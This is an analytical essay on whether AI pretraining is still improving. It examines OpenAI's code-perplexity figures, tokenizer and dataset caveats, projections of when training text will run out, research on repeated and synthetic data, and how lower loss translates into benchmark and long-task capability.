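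In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) read the figures as confirming his argument from the year before that pretraining had kept improving but had become boring, while reasoning attracted the attention. The claim that pretraining kept improving is easier to defend for 2026 than for 2025.

### How fast did the loss fall?

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex, the loss fell by 0.042 in almost three years, or about 0.015 a year. From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2, it fell by 0.110 in less than ten months, or at least 0.14 a year. The later rate is nearly ten times the earlier one.

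Progress in the earlier period was even slower than the average suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The people who said in 2025 that OpenAI's base models had stopped getting better were therefore partly right, since by this measure the ones in its main products had barely improved.

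Pretraining research may have advanced even though the loss stayed the same. A developer can use a better training method either to lower the loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which costs less to run. GPT-4o was far cheaper for customers than GPT-4 had been. A chart of loss doesn't show such savings, so the flat stretch may partly reflect developers' choice to make models cheaper instead of lowering the loss.

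GPT-4.5 is the exception in those years, and the most interesting point on the chart for the wall debate. Mowshowitz places it about level with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model that came after GPT-5.3 Codex, which has a loss of 0.871, and before GPT-5.6 Sol, whose base model seems to be near 0.82. If the loss fell steadily through that series, GPT-4.5 lies somewhere between 0.82 and 0.87. So the model that seemed to prove the wall predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-4 did, and better than GPT-5.2 did ten months later. More compute had lowered the loss, but the lower loss was less useful than people had hoped.

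It is harder to tell whether the loss fell by as much as the scaling law forecasts. GPT-4's loss was 0.913. With an exponent of 0.15, a tenfold increase in compute would lower it to 0.79 if the floor is 0.5, or to 0.82 if the floor is 0.6. GPT-4.5's loss was probably at or somewhat above those values. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent or the floor for this code, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models, so a shortfall of a few hundredths means very little.

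GPT-4.5 also weakens the evidence for a sudden acceleration. If we track only the lowest loss OpenAI had reached at each date, and GPT-4.5 was at 0.87, the record fell nearly three times as fast in the 21 months after its release as in the two years before, but if it was at 0.83, the two rates are about the same. The unreleased internal model shifts the comparison back towards an acceleration, but a good part of the sharp bend in 2026 comes from OpenAI returning to smaller base models after GPT-4.5 and then catching up with its own record.

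### Compute or research?

The figures rule out the strongest version of the wall claim, that base models could no longer improve by any affordable means. GPT-6.2's loss is well below that of every earlier model in the table, and the internal model's is lower still. But the figures don't show that returns to compute are healthy, because the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is date, not training compute. Raschka, who otherwise praises the chart, says he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis.

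Without that plot we can't tell how much each cause contributed. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't divide the credit between research and compute. The old scaling law still holds if compute was the main cause, but if research was, OpenAI moved to a better curve that could still be shallow, with little improvement from adding compute.

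The unknown floor adds to the difficulty. With an unchanged recipe and an exponent of 0.15, the fall from 0.871 to 0.761 would have required about four times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, about ten times if it is 0.5, and about 32 times if it is 0.6. So even if OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 had used ten times the compute of GPT-5.3 Codex, analysts could still disagree about the result. An analyst who assumed a floor of 0.5 could call it on trend, one who assumed 0.3 could call it worse than the trend, and one who assumed 0.6 could see a large contribution from research.

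Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know the floor. He predicts that progress in perplexity will appear to slow as models approach it, and that smaller gains will then bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is reasonable, but it makes perplexity an awkward test of scaling, because a slowdown near the floor would look the same as a failing scaling law. He evidently thinks loss can still fall, since he extrapolates from recent progress to losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

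A third possible cause, besides more compute and better methods, is a larger share of code in the training data. Raschka mentions choosing that share as the kind of dull work that still brings gains. Suppose a developer triples the amount of code without changing the total amount of data. If code behaved like a separate dataset under the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited data would fall by about 26% on code and could rise slightly on everything else. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to favour code. The loss on code could therefore fall even if progress on ordinary prose had slowed, and OpenAI's series includes no results on prose to check this.

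### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. He also passes on a worry that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. OpenAI moved from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one of about 200,000 in GPT-4o.

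A larger vocabulary can include longer pieces of text as single tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the same text equally well overall. If the new tokens held 3% more code on average, for example, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.940 instead of 0.913. The fall from there to GPT-5.3 Codex would be 0.069 instead of 0.042, and the speed-up in 2026 would shrink from nearly tenfold to about sixfold.

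So an uncorrected tokenizer change would have hidden progress in the flat years and exaggerated the bend, much as Ord suspects. But it would not affect the fall during 2026, provided that OpenAI kept the same tokenizer throughout that year. The artefact would therefore only slightly weaken the claim that pretraining still improves models, but would seriously weaken the claim that it has accelerated tenfold.

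The dataset is small, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them, and much of the error cancels when we compare one model with another. Chance alone is unlikely to produce the large fall from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2. Such a small sample can't represent text in general, though. One company's code follows its own conventions and uses particular libraries, and a model may get better at predicting those without getting better at much else.

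The age of the code could also matter. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. If the snapshot is recent, it will contain libraries that GPT-4 wasn't trained on, and later models could predict them simply because they were trained on newer documentation. The snapshot may also contain code written by OpenAI's own models, which later OpenAI models might predict easily. Both effects would favour recent models. But GPT-5.2 had much newer training data than GPT-4 and still had about the same loss, so newer data alone can't have helped much. I know of no evidence either way on the effect of model-written code.

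Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise a different objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that developers can manipulate the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, though it could be extremely capable. They also ask whether it would count as manipulation if a company trained its models to predict several tokens at once, switched to an odd tokenizer, or added data that made the loss worse in a way that is hard to undo. They are concerned with future limits, under which a company would want its loss to look high. No such limit existed when OpenAI trained the models on its chart, so deliberate manipulation probably doesn't explain past results. But the examples show that the measure can be a poor guide to a model's quality once developers have a reason to manipulate it.

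I think the fall in 2026 is probably real, but its steepness is uncertain. Larsen and colleagues have reservations about the metric but still accept the acceleration as remarkable. A second dataset would do a lot to settle the matter. Ideally, it would contain ordinary prose written after the newest model's training data ends, with results in bits per byte so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison.

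### Evidence from other developers

Microsoft provided the closest thing to an outside check. Within days of OpenAI's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He called the numbers directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, and he put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

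A second company's model has now beaten GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Codex on OpenAI's own code, which makes it less likely that the low losses of 2026 come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the two companies have worked together closely. One model also doesn't establish a trend, and we can't place it on a scaling curve without knowing its training compute.

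Differences between tokenizers again complicate comparisons beyond that pair. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) find that tokenizers divide text so differently across models and kinds of text that a naive reading of token counts is misleading. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, compared 19 models and found that differences in tokenization can shift measured perplexity by up to 21.6%. That is a difference of about 0.2 in loss, more than the entire fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. PYMNTS also reports Suleyman's own warning that scores from different labs are generally not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think this is solvable, because a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

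Google has said that its pretraining improved but has published no comparable series. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better post-training, and said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. He knew more than any outsider, but he also had a product to promote. His statement is some evidence that pretraining had not reached a general limit in 2025, when OpenAI's main base models hardly improved, but it doesn't show how much compute the jump took. I have found no loss figures for Gemini 4 either.

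Anthropic hasn't published its losses, though Mowshowitz has called on it to. When OpenAI's figures appeared, Hindustan Times noted that no such details were available from other labs. Microsoft is the only exception I know of. We therefore can't say whether the flat stretch from 2023 to 2025 was industry-wide or specific to OpenAI, which had its own reasons to prioritize reasoning.

Open-weight models are easier to study, because anyone can run them on any text and correct for the tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy did this and found that Meta's Llama Scout performed substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters (those used for each token). A large model with a poor recipe can evidently perform worse than a small one with a good recipe, which makes the suspicion about Grok 4 more plausible. Comparisons of models from different developers therefore mix the effects of scale and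 skill. To measure the return to compute alone, a developer would have to train a family of models with one recipe at several budgets and report the loss of every model, including the largest, on the same text.

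## Will text models run out of training data?

In line with Sutskever's warning about the supply of text, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice as much text, so demand for text doubles every year while supply barely grows. The date when demand overtakes supply depends on how much usable text exists and how developers use it.

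### How much text there is

Most of this literature relies on an estimate from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper led by Epoch AI researchers, who rewrote it in 2024. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web. To estimate how many pages it holds, they measured how often certain words appear in a large sample of web text and compared this with the number of results Google reports for the same words. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After simulating the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

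Much of that text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the usable amount by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. With values near the middle of both ranges, 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 100 trillion usable ones, which count as about 400 trillion with repetition. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a shorter web version of the paper, puts this effective stock at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already includes repetition, so repeating text can't also postpone the date the stock runs out.

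The two adjustments matter more than the page count, as the paper's revision shows. The 2022 version estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that training would use it all by 2024. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied the estimate by another two to five, and the predicted date moved to 2028. Epoch AI does not appear to have revised that date since.

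### When training would use it all

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One continues the historical trend, in which the datasets of notable language models grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the trend reaches about 330 trillion in 2028. The other projection starts from compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and substituting that into C = 6ND gives

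D = √(20C/6)

The combined forecast for when a training run will use the whole stock of text has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. By the formula, that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters on about 410 trillion tokens.

The median date now looks early for compute-optimal training. Josh You expected a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027 at the earliest. If it happens then and compute grows fourfold each year afterward, pretraining runs would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP around 2030.

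But developers often depart from the 20-token rule. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can pay to train a smaller model on more text than the rule advises, which researchers call overtraining. If compute stays the same and the number of tokens per parameter rises fivefold, the model shrinks by √5 and its training data grows by √5, or about 2.2 times. For a run of 10^27 FLOP:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
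|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 100 | 1.3 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 2,000 | 0.29 trillion | 577 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues consider fivefold overtraining reasonable. The shortage would then come about a year earlier, with a training run of roughly 6 × 10^27 FLOP. At a hundredfold, as in the last row, a single run would need more than the entire effective stock. But overtraining this extreme would exhaust the web only if developers applied it to their largest runs. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 nearly a hundredfold, but the model was so small that it needed only about 15 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version, at 214 tokens per parameter, was overtrained about 11-fold.

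Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens of private text, but adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and rival companies own the platforms. Paying people to write isn't a practical alternative either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

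### Repeating the same text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated data helps. One 8.7-billion-parameter model read 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes through the data, called epochs, kept helping up to about 16, after which the gains shrank quickly.

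Their scaling law replaces the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count D′:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs after the first, and R\* a fitted constant of about 15. With that value, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

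The data penalty B/D^β can shrink towards zero with unlimited fresh text, but repeating limited text can't bring it below B/(16U)^β, however long training goes on. At Chinchilla's β of 0.28, endless repetition would remove a little over half of the penalty that remains after one epoch. The law similarly limits the value of extra parameters, so the loss levels off above the floor E.

Even this is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because the formula never lets the loss rise. A model that reads the same text too often starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

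L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R·N/U

Here D counts every token used in training, including repeats, and P is a fitted constant. Repeats still lower the data penalty, but each epoch adds to the overfitting penalty, and adds more if the model is large for its dataset. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues had 500 million unique tokens and a limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Following the Muennighoff law, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven epochs and reached a loss of 2.96. Following a fuller version of the new law, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs and reached 2.88.

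The two groups seem to give opposite advice, since Muennighoff and colleagues favour adding epochs slightly faster than parameters. Chai and Xiong (2026) argue in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that studies of repetition often disagree because they hold different things fixed. If the dataset stays the same, larger models should train for fewer epochs. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If the dataset grows with the model, the best number hardly changes.

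They also measured the value of repeated text directly. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs, by which point the text was worth roughly 2.5 to 3 times its size. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs, and the text was worth roughly 5.5 times its size. If these results from small models carry over to larger ones, the multiplier of three to five in the Epoch AI estimate looks slightly high for compute-optimal models and about right for overtrained ones.

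The arrangement of the repeats also matters. With the same number of tokens, training on one portion of the data several times before moving to the next led to a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that repeating a moderately sized part of the data many times does more harm than repeating a large part a few times.

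### Getting more out of each token

Chai and Xiong found a limit to how far extra compute can lower the loss when training on a fixed dataset. With 500 million unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any further compute raised it. But they used the same training recipe throughout, and the limit depends on the recipe.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited compute. The usual recipe of more epochs and more parameters eventually overfitted, so they strengthened weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes memorizing harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the customary one. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated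 limit to 3.27. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss achievable by increasing both the number and the size of the models averaged.

That gain comes on top of any gain from repeating data, which the usual recipe already did. If it held at the frontier, it would cover about two years of growth in dataset sizes at the historical rate. That is far from certain, because Llama 3's dataset was 75,000 times larger than the one in these experiments. The paper's extrapolation predicts that the gain persists, but its experiments come nowhere near that scale. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it involves training several oversized models for many epochs. Running the result need not take as much, because a single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the benefit.

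### Text written by models

Models can generate text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's systems reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is harder to show that a new model learns anything from such synthetic text.

The largest controlled study of synthetic data so far had mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, to compare ordinary web text with web pages rewritten by a model and textbooks composed by a model from keywords. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. But a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets.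 The comparison probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the web text was unfiltered and the rewriting also cleaned it up. A developer who already filters carefully may gain less.

Rewriting also runs into diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) went back to their 200 million tokens and added up to 32 rewritten versions of every document. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as if they had 1.48 times as much real text, and then levelled off. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised the gain to 1.80 times, with less sign of a plateau. A Llama model wrote all the additions, and it had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge in that model's training data, a benefit that a frontier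 developer can't count on. The researchers acknowledge this but present evidence that it doesn't explain the whole gain.

Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. A model trained on a finite sample misses some rare words and facts and generates others too rarely. If the next model trains only on that output, more of the rare material disappears, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and drifts away from what people write. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to errors from finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

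How much generated data harms a model depends largely on whether developers keep the original text. Replacing the old data with generated data in every round can make models worse without limit, according to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). Adding generated data to everything collected so far is much safer, though *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) records a dispute over whether this prevents collapse or only delays it. The quality of the first model and the share of real data that remains also matter, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Diffusion models have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up from round to round when only a tenth of the training data was fresh.

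The review also claims that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Kang and colleagues got from a mixture that was one third synthetic. The results differ partly because Kang and colleagues tested a single round, while collapse builds up over many. Rewritten pages caused no degradation in their tests, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. A developer who keeps its old web data and adds rewritten documents is therefore fairly safe. New web data is riskier because it contains generated text that nobody has labelled.

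### Does scarcity bend the curve?

If the supply of text were fixed, loss would fall more slowly as compute grew. In a compute-optimal model, about half of the reducible loss comes from limited model size and half from limited data. A larger model reduces only the first half. Halving the reducible loss normally takes about 100 times more compute, so the most that developers could still gain from larger models is roughly what they would normally gain from that increase. Villalobos and colleagues find the same limit for a fixed 300 trillion tokens. They estimate that reaching it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and that progress could continue at a slowing rate for three to six years before a plateau.

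Better methods delay that plateau and lower the loss at which it occurs, but they don't remove it. Getting five times as much from each token has the same effect as finding five times as much text. To avoid the plateau altogether, developers would have to keep finding such gains year after year, or find a kind of synthetic data that adds information instead of rewording existing text. They have the best chance in mathematics and programming, where software can check the output.

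A scarcity of general text will probably make progress harder for some years before stopping it. A compute-optimal run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, less than the estimated 100 trillion unique usable ones. Smaller languages reached the limit long ago. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian each have around 100 million tokens of filtered web text. In experiments with that much text, repeating the data and using larger models cut the loss by more than half compared with a single compute-optimal epoch, but took about 7,000 times the compute.

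### Images, video and robot recordings

Villalobos and colleagues put the world's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, counting each picture or second of video as 30 tokens. Those are rough conversions for training language models, and a model that has to generate every pixel may learn more from each picture. The usable supply is smaller, because the image figure covers all photos taken over ten years, most of them private, and neither figure is adjusted for copyright or near-identical frames. But cameras can produce more. If every image sensor made in 2020 recorded for a year, the result would be about 1,000 times the existing stock of video. Robotics has no large stock of recordings to collect, because a useful one has to pair what the robot saw with the movements it made, and people don't upload such recordings as a by-product of daily life.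 A company that records its own robots can usually settle the legal rights in advance, but it has to pay for every hour of recording.

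## Does better prediction still produce more capable text models?

A lower loss is worth paying for only if it makes a model better at work that people want done, and models with lower loss aren't always more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-5.2 did ten months later, but GPT-5.2 was much more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. GPT-4 had about the same loss as GPT-5.2 but scores 126.

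One reason is that the loss averages over every token, while success at a task may depend on very few. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether a proof works, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 10% to 50%. The better model succeeds five times as often, but its average loss is only 0.016 lower. Another model could achieve the same reduction by raising the probability of every correct token by a relative 1.6%, which would be too small a change to notice.

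Post-training also changes how a model uses what it learned. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared base models with post-trained ones. Base models came close to the best post-trained scores for their compute on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fell far short on hard maths and following instructions. Base models with more compute also quite often scored lower than base models with less.

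### Why benchmark curves flatten

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by nine. A model that starts at about 1% goes to about 10%, then 50%, 90% and 99%. The gains are about 9, 40, 40 and 9 percentage points, although the odds improve by the same factor each time. The scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Someone who saw only the small gain at either end might think that scaling hardly helped or had stopped helping.

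For the ECI, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of this kind to each benchmark, giving the score expected from a model at each level of the index. A benchmark with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range of the index than one with a steep curve, where scores soon reach the top. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

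### What score can a given budget reach?

Zhang and colleagues studied how high a score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They took about 5,000 results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models and ran the same six tests on more than 2,000 other models released up to March 2026. They estimated the compute used to train each model's base model.

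An average would have mixed good post-training with bad, and a maximum would have depended on a few freak results. They therefore fitted a curve that 98% of the models at any level of compute should fall below:

q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The score starts at y₀, rises by L in total and climbs faster if b is larger. In the fit, a model above the curve costs 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up to the 98% mark. At 10^24 FLOP, with all periods of the leaderboard pooled, it gives these limits:

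| Test | What it covers | Attainable score | Limit over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | rose early on |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge in many subjects | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition maths | 54% | kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |

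To see whether a limit was stable, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve on models from one period and checked it against models from the next, ending in March 2025. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. A curve that was far too high would also pass this check, because the share can't exceed 100%. But the check does detect newer models exceeding the old limit, and a second measure, which penalizes curves that are too high, was stable too. The old limits also mostly held for the additional models, with maths as the main exception.

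On those four tests, better methods did little to raise the score developers could reach with a given amount of compute, so they needed more compute to score higher. This is fairly direct evidence that scaling still helped, at least for open-weight models, but how much it helped is less clear. A flat limit that ignored compute missed the 98% target by an average of 3.6 points across the six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The checks also covered only the range of compute common to both periods, so they don't show what score a developer could reach with 10^27 FLOP.

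### Small errors and long tasks

A benchmark made of short questions can understate what a small improvement is worth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, where a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting that equal to one half gives the length of task the model completes half the time:

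H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, but it can do tasks ten times as long. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H.

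A small gain can therefore be valuable, but it may still take a lot of compute. Suppose the error rate falls with compute as the reducible loss did in the invented example, with an exponent of 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts errors by 29% and lengthens tasks by 41%. Making tasks ten times longer would take about 4.6 million times the compute. Real error rates may fall faster. If they don't, compounding alone can't explain why the tasks that models can complete have lengthened so quickly.

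Sinha and colleagues tested how the length of task a model can complete grows with its size, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models did the first step almost perfectly. Larger models kept the total correct for considerably more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, though each family had at most four sizes to compare.

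Yet the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The independence assumption fails because the models become less accurate as they go, partly because the text gets longer and partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Planting wrong totals in the record of earlier turns lowered accuracy at turn 100, and planting more of them lowered it further. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Scale therefore largely removed the decline caused by longer text, but not the decline caused by earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by the planted errors.

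In another test, the model had to add up many numbers within a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If mistakes were independent, the models would be about 99.99% and 99.95% accurate per step, and both would get full marks on any ordinary test of single steps. A short program could do the same sums without error, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Mistakes may also not be independent if a model can correct them. Programmers find and fix most of theirs, and a model that can do so may finish a far longer task than the formula predicts.

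### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that scale deserves so much credit. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that it isn't. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarizes her examples. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also finds a wider trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of leaderboard results.

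Llama 3 8B also scores higher than Falcon 180B on the Epoch index, 116 to 112, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But the number of parameters is only one part of scale. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Falcon was also inefficient for its time. Llama 2 70B came out two months earlier, used less than a quarter of Falcon's compute and scores 114.

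More importantly, Hooker compares models from different years, so the methods and the data changed along with the size. The Epoch index lets us compare Meta's models both across generations and within each one:

| Generation | 7–8 billion parameters | 65–70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 96 | 110 | none |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 98 | 114 | none |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 116 | 123 | none |
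| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 115 | 125 | 129 |

As Hooker would expect, Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size. But in every row, the larger model beats the smaller one. Because Meta's methods and data improved, a new small model can overtake an old large one whether or not scale still helps.

The table supports Hooker somewhat. The gap between the first two columns was 14 or 15 points in 2023 and 6 to 10 in 2024, and the 405-billion-parameter model scored less than 4 points higher with nearly six times the parameters. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the narrowing could be noise, but it could also mean that size was starting to matter less.

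In newer families, too, larger models mostly score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 156, its mini version 149 and its nano version 146. There are exceptions, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which scores slightly higher than the full-sized Inkling.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hooker's claim on leaderboard data and found that whether it holds depends on the subject. For the most recent models with 13 billion parameters, they estimate an attainable score of 94% on the hard maths test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models keep a clear lead. A small model can store only a limited number of facts, and post-training doesn't raise that limit much. On both tests, the estimated effect of size on the odds of a correct answer was also greater for recent models than for early ones. On maths, though, small models are already so close to the maximum score that larger models can gain little.

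The maths result can be consistent with another finding in the paper, that the limit on maths rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute, because small models can also use a lot of compute. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

Hooker's examples are more convincing as a warning about the financial risk of building large models. If a model can overtake one twenty times its size within a year, whoever paid for the larger model has very little time to earn back the cost.

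### How fast do methods improve?

Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to cutting compute by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Magic claims far larger gains for its own recipe.

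Much of the spread comes from the choice of comparison. Llama 3 8B came out seven months after Falcon 180B and did better with a fifth of the compute. It also did better than Llama 2 70B, which was nine months older, with about 85% of the compute. The first comparison suggests extremely fast progress, but the second is consistent with little.

The gain from a better method can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined an estimate that new methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, tested by removing them one at a time from small models, accounted for a factor of less than ten. Counting others from the literature brought the total to less than 100. Most of the remaining gain came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language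 models. The two designs have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

Suppose the old design has an exponent of 0.10 and the new one has 0.12, both start at the same loss, and neither loss has a floor. After a tenfold increase in compute, the old design needs 1.6 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. After a 100,000-fold increase, it needs ten times as much. A developer who tested the new design only on small models might well have discarded it.

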